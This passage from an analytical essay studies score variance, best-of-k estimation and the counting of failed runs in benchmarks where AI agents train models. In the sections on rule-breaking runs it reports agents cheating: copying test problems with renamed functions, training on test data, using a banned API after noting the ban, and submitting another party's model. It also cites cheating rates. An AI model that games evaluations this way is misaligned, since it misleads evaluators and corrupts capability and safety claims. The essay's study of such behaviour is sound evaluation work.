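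With that spread, the difference between two three-pass averages has a standard error of 2.1 points. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.6 points and fourth-placed GPT-5.4 by 3.0, so the order at the top was largely uncertain. If the spread is still about the same, the *TrainExplorer* system's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly one standard deviation of a single pass.

A total also averages 28 agent runs, which hides most of the variation in each. If all 28 runs vary independently and by the same amount, a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the weighted total corresponds to about 12 points in a single run. In practice, the variation differs widely between runs, because scores on some benchmarks stay near zero. Still, 12 points is more relevant than 2.5 to a developer whose safety claim concerns one ability.

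Rank and colleagues report much larger spreads for single benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.9 ± 17.8 on function calling and 41.0 ± 19.3 on school arithmetic. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 30.8 ± 50.8 on function calling, even though scores can only range from 0 to 100.

They do not explain which scores these figures combine. They may have averaged the four base models in each pass and then taken the standard deviation of the three averages. If the benchmarks vary independently, the standard deviation of the total should then be

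$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sum_i \hat{w}_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the weight of benchmark $i$ and $\sigma_i$ its spread. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max this gives 4.7 points, almost twice the reported 2.5. Alternatively, they may have taken the standard deviation separately for each base model and averaged the four results. An average over four models varies only half as much as a single model, so the total should then have a standard deviation of 2.3, close to the reported value.

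The odd function-calling figure offers another clue. The scores 1.5, 1.5 and 89.4 have a mean of 30.8 and a standard deviation of 50.8, and 1.5 is the average score of the untrained base models. If these are the averages of three passes, the agent must have succeeded with all four base models in one pass and failed with all four in the other two. When four of twelve independent runs succeed, they all fall in the same pass only once in 165 times. If the figure is instead an average over base models, the agent succeeded about once in three runs with each model, which is far less surprising. (Rank and colleagues cannot have pooled all twelve scores, because twelve scores with this mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 46.)

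This evidence favours the calculation by base model but is not conclusive. Averaged over all ten agents, the reported spread of the totals is 2.5 points, while the first calculation predicts 3.5 and the second 1.8. For some single agents, the reported spread is above both predictions or below both. Whichever calculation is right, most agent runs on function calling either failed completely or succeeded almost completely. In some of the failed runs, Rank and colleagues caught this agent training on the test data and assigned the base model's score, so those failures do not show a lack of skill.

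The same agent at medium effort appears as 19.7 ± 2.5 in the main results and as 19.7 ± 8.3 in a comparison of reasoning-effort settings. At least one of the spreads must be wrong or calculated differently. Rank and colleagues conclude that medium effort worked best, ahead of high effort at 17.2 ± 0.84. With three passes each, the 2.5-point lead is 1.6 standard errors if the smaller spread is right and 0.5 if the larger one is, so the evidence for their conclusion is weak either way.

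### When the agent only chooses the data

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a narrower job. The agent picks training data from Hugging Face, a public collection of data sets and models, and chooses a few settings. A standard program then fine-tunes the base model. After each of five rounds, the agent sees how the model performs in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming, and can change its choices. The final scores come from questions the agent has never seen.

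Wang and colleagues used three seeds for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They report the spread in each subject for one base model, Qwen3-4B. Most standard deviations are between 1 and 3 points, but Claude's final models had one of 5.6 in mathematics and GPT's had one of 6.9 in programming. Some average gains are smaller than their standard deviations. For example, Claude's best models, as judged by the scores it could see, gained 1.4 points in science with a standard deviation of 2.7. Their gain of 6.9 points in programming, with a standard deviation of 2.0, is much more convincing.

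It is unclear whether these seeds repeat the agent's work. Wang and colleagues call them "training seeds" and count nine independent runs of data selection, one for each combination of three agents and three base models, which suggests that they trained several times on the same choices of data. But they also compare the data sets that the same agent chose in two runs on the same base model, and for that the agent would have had to start again. If only the training changed, the reported spreads leave out the variance between the agent's recipes, $\sigma_A^2$, and so understate the uncertainty in claims about the agents.

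That missing part could be large, because a single choice of data can change the score a lot. In a run with the base model Olmo-3-7B, Claude first filtered a mathematics collection for concise solutions, to fit more examples into the token budget. The model's mathematics score fell by 20.1 points. In the next round, Claude started again from the base model with the same training settings but chose long worked solutions, and the score rose above its original level. With only one round, the agent's result would have differed by more than 20 points depending on which idea it tried first.

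Wang and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in three harnesses, with one run each. The average gain over the five subjects was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw, an open-source harness. If the subjects vary independently, the spreads between seeds imply a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 1.5 points for each average. The gap between Codex and Claude Code could then easily be due to chance. The gap between Codex and CheetahClaw is probably real, unless the agents' own choices add much more variation than the seeds captured.

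### Steady engineering and rare insights

The same agent can be very consistent on one task and erratic on another. In *Automating ML for Science*, agents had twelve hours and eight H200 processors to improve the best published model on a scientific benchmark, and a separate agent scored the result on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 ran four times on each of six benchmarks, with the following percentage improvements over the published model.

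| Benchmark | Subject | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Changing objects in the sky | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| DART-Eval | Activity of DNA regions | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| TIDMAD | Dark-matter signals | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| CheMixHub | Chemical mixtures | 11.9 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench | Images of Mars | 46.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 1.5 |
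| PFDelta | Electricity grids | 64.4 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 19.6 |

Large gains can be reliable. On Mars-Bench, most of the improvement came from replacing part of the network with a stronger one, and the agent found this change in every run. On DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the agent got about half of its usual gain when the researchers allowed it to change only numerical settings such as the learning rate. The agent can find gains of that kind in many different runs.

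In PFDelta, a network predicts the state of an electricity grid, and the error measure is how badly its predictions violate the balance of power. The large improvements depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective. In the originally reported run, the agent added the error measure to that objective. It found the decisive change in two of the four runs and achieved only about half as much improvement in the other two.

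That one benchmark could have changed which model had the higher average. The main comparison used a single scored run on each of 20 benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an average improvement of 10.4 percent, against 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the PFDelta run had given 29.4 instead of 64.4, the average for Opus would have been about 8.7, below Sonnet's. *Automating ML for Science* sensibly does not use the averages to rank the models.

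Some of the small spreads are partly due to the scoring. The Mars-Bench result averages seven training seeds and the ATAT result averages five trained models, which removes much of the random variation from training. DART-Eval and TIDMAD results were just as consistent without this averaging, but four runs would often miss an outcome that occurs only one time in ten.

### What makes the spread large

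PFDelta and function calling have something in common, which is that the runs fall into two groups. Suppose a run scores $H$ with probability $p$ and $L$ otherwise. The standard deviation is then

$$\sigma = (H-L)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Run-to-run variation is largest when the agent succeeds half the time, and it disappears when the agent always succeeds or always fails. On PFDelta, scores fall into two groups, at about 65 and 31 percent, so an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard deviation of 17 points. On function calling, the gap between the groups is about 88 points, so an agent that succeeds one time in three has a standard deviation of 41 points.

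Function calling splits this way because the test accepts a command only if its syntax is correct and its values match exactly. A model that has not learned the format therefore gets almost everything wrong, whatever else it can do. A similar effect probably inflated the largest gain that Wang and colleagues found, from 23.7 to 38.5 in medicine. The base model often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option, and part of the gain came from learning to do so.

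The November results in *TrainExplorer* suggest that this split persists among newer agents. On function calling, Grok 4.5 scored 1.5, the same as the untrained models, although it greatly improved the same base models at arithmetic and programming. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47.1, well below the 76.9 of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94.4 over the four base models, which leaves little room for even one failure, so its spread must be much smaller than that of GPT-5.1 Codex Max in March. An evaluator who uses an old agent's standard deviation to plan tests of a new agent may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the variance. For example, an agent that used to fail every time will become less predictable when it starts to succeed.

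Short tests add random variation to scores. If a model answers a share $q$ of $m$ independent questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. This is 4.0 points for a model that scores 5 percent on AIME, which has 30 questions. Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.0 ± 3.5 on AIME in March, so chance could explain much or all of that spread. On the 448 science questions of GPQA, the same agent's models scored 25.5 ± 5.8. Chance alone would produce a spread of only about 2 points there, so most of the spread must come from real differences between the trained models.

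AIME is the shortest of these tests and has the largest weight in the PostTrainBench total. One more correct answer from each of the four base models raises the total by 0.75 points, nearly half of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

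## How should crashed and rule-breaking runs be counted?

Part of the spread between runs comes from runs that have no ordinary score. An agent may run out of time before it saves a model, deliver code that fails when the evaluators run it, train on the test questions, or submit a model that somebody else trained. The evaluators must decide how to count such runs, and their choice can greatly change the average and the standard deviation.

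### One set of runs, four averages

Suppose a base model scores 10 on a test and an agent tries five times to improve it. Three runs produce models that score 30, 34 and 38. One run ends without a saved model. In the fifth run, the agent trains on the test questions, and its model scores 78.

| Treatment of the two problem runs | Scores in the average | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
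| Drop both | 30, 34, 38 | 34.0 | 4.0 |
| Score both as zero | 30, 34, 38, 0, 0 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Give both the base model's score | 30, 34, 38, 10, 10 | 24.4 | 13.4 |
| Base score for the crash, keep the 78 | 30, 34, 38, 10, 78 | 38.0 | 24.8 |

Dropping both runs shows how good the model is when a run works and follows the rules. For someone who has to use the result of a single run, the crash should get the base model's score, because that person still has the base model. Scoring the crash as zero makes sense only if a failed run leaves nothing usable, for example when the agent has to write a program from scratch. Keeping the rule-breaking run's 78 makes sense only if the score reflects real ability and the forbidden data would be available in practice.

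The safest choice is to report the problem runs separately. For example, a report could say that three of five runs produced a valid model, with a mean score of 34 and a standard deviation of 4, one produced nothing, and one trained on the test and scored 78. Readers can then calculate any row of the table themselves. Some evaluators replace a bad run with a new one, which is much like dropping it. They should still publish the number of replacements, because otherwise readers can't work out the failure rate.

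A formula shows why even a few resets matter. Let $m$ and $s$ be the long-run mean and standard deviation of valid runs, $b$ the base score and $c$ the share of runs that evaluators reset to it. Then

$$\text{mean} = (1-c)\,m + c\,b, \qquad \text{variance} = (1-c)\,s^2 + c(1-c)(m-b)^2$$

With $m = 34$, $s = 4$ and $b = 10$, resetting one run in ten raises the standard deviation from 4 to 8.1. Nearly four fifths of the variance then comes from the gap between valid runs and resets, not from differences among valid runs.

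A single zero had an even larger effect in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the agents' task is to write programs that answer test questions using a smaller language model, not to train models. On science questions, the three programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0, for a mean of 0.383 and a standard deviation of 0.332. Without the zero, the mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.014. Lu and colleagues traced several zeros in their tests to programs that did not save answers as they went, so a timeout erased everything. They take the large spreads as evidence that agents cannot yet do this work reliably. That is fair, but the mean of 0.383 is far from all three scores.

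### Resets in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues give the base model's score to runs that their AI judge flags. According to the project's website, they also give it to runs in which the agent submits no model or the evaluation fails with an error. A base score in their results can therefore reflect any of these outcomes. Many runs by Qwen3 Max stopped within three hours without valid model weights. GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking each match the untrained models' scores to the decimal on five of the seven benchmarks, so most of their runs on those benchmarks probably produced no model that counted toward the score.

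Rank and colleagues report 23 flags for forbidden data across five agents in the newer batch. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest total score, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Some of its violations look deliberate, such as when it copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names. Others could be oversights, such as training on a public data set that contains problems derived from HumanEval.

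Eight of the 12 flags were on HumanEval, where the agent had only 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, two thirds of the agent's HumanEval results are base scores, which average 12.8. The four valid runs must then have averaged roughly 50, about twice the reported average of 24.7. The exact figure depends on which base models the flagged runs used.

Dropping the eight runs would not give a fair average either. The judge never flagged this agent when it was training SmolLM3, so three of the four remaining runs would be on SmolLM3 and only one would be on any of the other three base models. Dropping runs is harmless only when the problem runs are spread evenly over the tasks.

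GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rules on the function-calling benchmark with three of the four base models, apparently by mistake. The benchmark's public data set has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often failed to notice. A reset treats this error the same way as deliberate copying.

### Ten runs out of 312

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found two kinds of violation among the ten rule-breaking runs in the main flight-delay experiment. Five runs added the labelled evaluation flights to their training data, and their classifiers scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. Their classifiers scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036.

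The seven highest scores in the experiment all came from these ten runs. Removing the ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the median run-to-run standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six means fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0095.

Although that gap is stable, the order of the harnesses changes. The table below shows the three harnesses with GLM-5.3 Flash. The last column scores the same runs under PostTrainBench's rule, so every rule-breaking run gets the starting code's score of 0.7148.

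| Harness | Rule-breaking runs out of 52 | Mean of all runs | Mean without rule-breaking runs | Mean with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0 | 0.7361 | 0.7361 | 0.7361 |
| Hermes | 5 | 0.7427 | 0.7379 | 0.7357 |
| OpenCode | 1 | 0.7417 | 0.7400 | 0.7395 |

Hermes ranks first, second or last depending on the counting rule. Its mean moves by 0.0070, more than the gap between the best and worst harness in any column.

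With the larger model GLM-5.3, eight of 156 runs broke the rules and another four delivered code that failed when scored. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka counted all twelve as failed attempts and reported the share of usable runs, 92.3 percent, next to the average quality. Two other runs delivered the starting code unchanged and kept its score, because the agents had followed the rules and found nothing they preferred. In the initial survey, three Codex runs never started because the server rejected the format of their requests. Scoring their folders would have given 0.7148, the score of the starting code still in them. The researchers sensibly left these runs out of the quality averages but reported them as failures of that combination of harness and server.

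### How common is rule-breaking elsewhere?

Rates of rule-breaking in other tests range from under 2 percent to nearly 80 percent. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a judge found forbidden data in one of 60 runs, and the researchers replaced that run with a new one. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) asked agents to improve published machine-learning models on 48 tasks. Agents gamed the scoring in up to 47.9 percent of runs with one harness, while checks found no gaming with the other.

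Moukpe and colleagues give a run zero if it games the scoring or if it follows the rules but fails to beat the published model. This makes their comparison of harnesses hard to interpret. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4 percent of runs with the first harness and 33.9 percent with the second, but part of that difference may come from GPT-5 following the rules more often rather than doing better research.

*CheatBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of task, reports cheating rates from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In a chess task, changing one sentence about which opponents the agent should be able to beat sharply reduced cheating. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), simulated users repeatedly pressed 13 agents to raise a score on data whose answers the agents could read. Explicitly telling agents not to exploit those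 answers cut the share of exploiting runs from 100 to 8.3 percent in one experiment. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a rate from one test applies to another.

Stronger models exploited the visible answers more often in *Chasing the Public Score*, with a rank correlation of 0.77. If this pattern held generally, resets would distort the strongest agents' results most. But the evidence from other tests is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second in PostTrainBench without being flagged, and *CheatBench* reports a cheating rate of 71.9 percent for GPT-6 Sol, more than six times that of Claude Opus 5.5.

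All these rates also depend on how well the evaluators detect violations. The instructions for PostTrainBench's judge cover test data and forbidden models but not other rules, such as the ban on generating training data through OpenAI's paid interface. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this ban, then broke it about four and a half hours later. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered a simple statistical check that would flag every run whose best score on the visible data was more than 0.03 above its score on the hidden data. This would have excluded two honest runs and missed two that had trained on the evaluation labels. Lu and colleagues report that their AI auditor agreed with a human on all eight runs of a trial, but seven were clear violations, so the trial provides little evidence of how often the auditor wrongly flags honest runs.

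### Resets and claims of inability

Resetting a rule-breaking run's score to that of an untrained model is reasonable when ranking agents, because cheating should not improve an agent's position. But when the scores are used to argue that an agent cannot produce a strong model, the reset can hide the most important evidence. The run may have produced a strong model, and resetting its score lowers the average without showing that the agent could not produce one.

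How a few runs are counted can decide the conclusion. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, and counting those attempts as successes would have put o3 well above human experts.

Developers who present a low average therefore need to check, for each kind of violation, whether the agent could do the same thing outside the test. It could usually pay for access to another language model, so a model trained on data from OpenAI's API should count in a safety argument even if it breaks the benchmark's rules. Extra labelled data may also be available. For example, an airline that wanted to predict delays would certainly train on its most recent flights. The runs that trained on the evaluation labels also still scored well above the rule-abiding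 runs on flights from the following year, which suggests that their classifiers really were better. Features computed from a whole batch would help a user who predicts delays for thousands of flights at once, but not one who asks about a single flight.

Runs in which the agent submits someone else's model are harder to count. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official post-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, which anyone can download. The resulting score doesn't measure the agent's skill at training. Outside the test, an attacker wouldn't need the agent to get a public model that already had the dangerous ability, and the agent couldn't take this shortcut if no such model existed.

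Another good reason to ignore contaminated scores is that the model may only have memorised the answers. MiniMax M2.5 trained a model on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Such a model may be no better at other science questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that supervised fine-tuning mostly leads models to memorise leaked test data, whereas reinforcement learning turns it into more general ability. Nearly all the training in PostTrainBench is supervised fine-tuning, so memorisation is a likely explanation for high scores in its contaminated runs.

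Breaking the rules does not guarantee a high score either. In the contaminated run in *Agent in a Bottle*, GLM 5.3 Flash had to build a detector of AI-written text and downloaded one partly trained on the test's data set. It reached an AUC of 0.857, while an honest run by Claude Opus 5 reached 0.925. Lu and colleagues kept flagged runs in their averages because their security measures blocked every attempt to cheat. In their tests, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.060 in a flagged run on software repair and 0.412 and 0.408 in its two clean runs. Including the flagged run lowers its average from 0.410 to 0.293, though that run is poor evidence of what the agent can do when it works on the task itself.

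Evaluators can often find out whether a contaminated score reflects real ability by testing the delivered model on new questions of the same kind. If the model still scores well and attackers could use the same means, the run counts as a success in the safety argument. If the score drops sharply, the run still doesn't count as a failure to build a good model, because the agent used its budget on a shortcut. The evaluators need to block the shortcut and run the agent again, as *Agent in a Bottle* did.

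Runs that a safeguard stops need the same care. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 flagged science questions as risky and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself. Scoring the others as zero would have measured its safeguards rather than its ability, and an inability argument has to hold even if those safeguards fail.

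## What changes when only the best of several runs is kept?

Someone who runs an agent once can expect roughly its mean score, but they can do much better by running it ten times and keeping the best model, as long as they can tell which model is best. Best-of-$k$ is the score of the best model among $k$ runs. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the equivalent is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

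The average result and the expected best result can differ a lot. In the four repeated runs of *Automating ML for Science*, Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published model by an average of 45.9 percent on Mars-Bench and 47.9 percent on PFDelta. A user who ran the agent twice and kept the better result could expect an improvement of 46.8 percent on Mars-Bench and 59.5 percent on PFDelta, where the runs vary far more.

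### Estimating best-of-k from a set of runs

Evaluators who have made $n$ runs can estimate best-of-k for any $k$ up to $n$. They could look only at the first $k$ runs, but it is better to average over every possible set of $k$ runs. If $c$ of the $n$ runs succeeded, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@k is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

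*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the matching formula for continuous scores. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, it is

$$\widehat{\text{best-of-}k} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}$$

The $i$-th lowest score, $x_{(i)}$, is the highest in a set of $k$ runs when the other $k-1$ scores come from the $i-1$ below it, which can happen in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ ways. The four PFDelta runs scored 29.4, 32.5, 64.4 and 65.3, which form six pairs. The best score is 65.3 in three pairs, 64.4 in two and 32.5 in one, so the average best-of-2 score is (3 × 65.3 + 2 × 64.4 + 32.5)/6 = 59.5. If an improvement above 60 percent counts as a success, two of the four runs succeeded. Only one of the six pairs contains no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

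Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true value if evaluators repeated the whole set of $n$ runs many times. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for continuous scores. Estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average. With a true success rate of one half, four runs and $k = 2$, this estimate averages 0.69, while the true value is 0.75.

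An unbiased estimate of best-of-$k$ from $n$ runs can still be imprecise. When $k$ equals $n$, there is only one set of $k$ runs to use, so the estimate is just the highest score observed. Ten runs therefore give a decent estimate of best-of-2 but a poor one of best-of-10.

### The bell curve and its limits

If scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best-of-k is $\mu + \kappa_k\sigma$, where $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

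| Runs, $k$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa_k$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The first few extra runs bring most of the gain. Going from one run to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations to the expected best score, and going from ten to a hundred adds less than one more standard deviation. Single PostTrainBench runs have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the best of ten would average about 18 points above the mean.

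This calculation can be badly wrong when the scores do not follow a bell curve. For PFDelta, it predicts a best-of-10 score of 47.9 + 1.54 × 19.6 = 78 percent, although the four scores give no reason to think the agent could reach 78.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose two agents usually score between 20 and 40, but one of them has a 2 percent chance of scoring 90 on each run. That agent has an 82 percent chance of never scoring 90 in ten runs, but a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in fifty. Evaluators who saw only ten ordinary scores could not tell which of the two agents they had tested, so they could not know its best-of-50 score.

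No unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when $k$ is larger than the number of runs, $n$. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, a polynomial of degree $k$ in $p$. The average value of any quantity calculated from the successes and failures of $n$ runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, so when $k$ is larger than $n$ the two cannot agree for every $p$. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) uses a similar argument for a related limit on how many scores per candidate evaluators need to judge a selection method. Evaluators can still extrapolate by assuming a shape for the upper tail of the score distribution, but the assumption largely determines the answer.

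### RE-Bench and the value of starting again

In 2024, METR introduced RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended research-engineering tasks in machine learning. RE-Bench reports score@k, the expected best score among $k$ runs, under different time budgets. An eight-hour budget, for example, allows one eight-hour run or sixteen half-hour runs.

Crediting the agent with its best score on these tasks is fair because it can usually see its score as it works. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by METR researcher joelbkr, points out that a simple program could start one attempt after another and deliver the highest-scoring solution. The scores of early models such as o1-preview kept rising as attempts were added, although METR's staff had expected them to level off. Scores within a single attempt typically did level off.

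Later uses of these tasks have dropped the best-of-k measure. The tasks are now part of METR's time horizons, which rate a model by how long its hardest solvable tasks take a human. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per model. In the pass-or-fail results collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.97, which leaves almost no room for a second attempt to improve the result.

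Keeping the best of several runs can improve scores more on harder tasks, and agents often have time for extra runs. On PostTrainBench, joelbkr notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although they had ten. The remaining time would usually have been enough for at least one more full attempt.

Agents make better use of a large computing budget, however, when new attempts build on earlier ones. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents with eight processors on 30 data-science competitions and measured where each result would have placed among the human entrants. When every attempt started from scratch, the agents reached the 64th percentile after 24 hours and the 65th after 72. When new attempts built on the best earlier ones, the agents reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72. The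 gap between the two methods at 72 hours is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. Still, the best of k independent runs probably understates what a user could get by letting the agent learn from its earlier attempts.

### Three attempts, or ten, at predicting flight delays

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much repetition would help a user with a single task. They drew $k$ attempts from the 52 runs of each pairing in their main flight-delay experiment, rejected any that broke the rules or failed to run, and kept the one that scored best on the 100,000 flights the agents could see. They then looked up its score on the hidden flights.

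| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076, so repetition mainly protected against an unlucky run.

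If scores followed a normal distribution with the typical run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107, keeping the best run would raise the 5th percentile by 0.0245, the median by 0.0160 and the 95th percentile by 0.0099. The actual rise at the 5th percentile is almost exactly that large, but the rises at the median and 95th percentile are smaller than predicted. These agents seem to produce very good models less often than a normal distribution implies, at least on this task.

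Running an agent several times can also make up for a weaker language model. With three attempts, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash had a median of 0.7473, close to the 0.7482 that the larger GLM-5.3 reached with one. Comparing one agent's best of three runs with another's single run is therefore weak evidence of which agent is better.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka devised this selection rule after scoring the runs, so the analysis was not planned in advance. Their way of picking the winner was also unusually good. It gave the same medians as choosing directly by the hidden score would have, because a test on 100,000 flights is very precise. For the many users who have only a small or unreliable test, some of the best run's apparent advantage is luck.

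### Ten equally good recipes

The same problem arises within a single run when an agent delivers whichever of its models scored highest on validation data (examples set aside for comparing models). Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent that won medals in 70 percent of the MLE-bench competitions, saves its work at many points and picks the version with the best validation score. It is then graded on a different test.

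Suppose an agent tries ten recipes, all of which produce models with a true accuracy of 40 percent, and checks each model on 100 questions. Each validation score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/100}$, or 4.9 points, so the highest of the ten averages 40 + 1.54 × 4.9 = 47.5 percent. By chance, the agent appears to have found a recipe that is 7.5 points better than average, but the model would average 40 percent on new questions. The agent does harm if it reports the 47.5 or spends the rest of its budget refining a recipe that was only lucky, but choosing this model does no harm in itself, since the other nine are no better.

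Real recipes differ in quality, so selection usually brings some true gain as well. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how the two combine. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the models' true scores and $e$ that of the validation noise, and assume that both follow bell curves and that the noise is independent between models. The winner's expected advantage over the average model is then

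$$\underbrace{\kappa_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}_{\text{on validation}} \;=\; \underbrace{\kappa_k\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{real}} \;+\; \underbrace{\kappa_k\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

The table applies this to ten recipes with an average true accuracy of 40 percent.

| Spread in true accuracy | Validation questions | Winner's validation score | Winner's true accuracy | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
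| None | 100 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 points | 100 | 50.8 | 45.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 0.6 |

Adding questions to the validation test lowers the winner's validation score but improves the delivered model. Even when the test's noise is as large as the true spread between runs, selection brings 71 percent of the gain that a perfect test would. An attacker with only a rough way to compare models could therefore still benefit substantially from repeated attempts, which matters for safety claims.

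*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this kind of pure luck on a large collection of data sets. Reporting the best of ten training seeds inflated the AUC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of a hundred inflated it by 0.026. The second figure is 1.63 times the first, which matches the ratio of 2.51 to 1.54 in the bell-curve table. The inflation shrinks on larger data sets, but how fast is unclear. The paper reports that it declines with the square root of the number of examples and has practically vanished at 5,000. However, if the best-of-ten inflation is 0.016 at the typical size of 1,900 examples, a square-root decline would still leave about 0.010 at 5,000.

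Hu and Tang tested language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. With 16 validation questions, the final validation score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 validation questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, the reported gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These models rewrote instructions rather than training other models, but the statistical effect is the same when an agent chooses between trained models.

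Evaluators who calculate best-of-k from artifact scores face the same inflation. Suppose ten agent runs each deliver a model with a 5 percent chance of solving any AIME question. The highest of the ten scores on the 30 questions will average about 12 percent. Shah and Li show that scoring the winner once more, on another test, is enough to remove the bias. Evaluators then report the second score.

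### Noise or memorisation?

Luck can also mislead an agent that searches for many hours. Earlier researchers noticed that agents' true scores peaked and then fell as the search went on, and they blamed overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the fall by letting each agent split the data and calculate its own validation score. A mediocre program could then score high because of a lucky split, and later attempts would build on it.

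They then fixed the procedure by dividing the labelled data once, with 80 percent for training, 10 percent to guide the search and 10 percent to choose the final program. A separate system scored every program and showed the agent the score but not the answers. With this procedure, the agents rose from the 72nd to the 76th percentile between 24 and 72 hours. Without it, they went from about the 57th to about the 56th over the same period.

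Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline. Their best evidence is that choosing the final program with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with untouched data. If the agents had been memorising quirks of the search data, choosing with that data should have been clearly worse. But the new procedure changed several things at once, and one of those changes stopped agents from relying on faulty scoring code that had sometimes awarded perfect scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for fixed, external scoring, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing noise.

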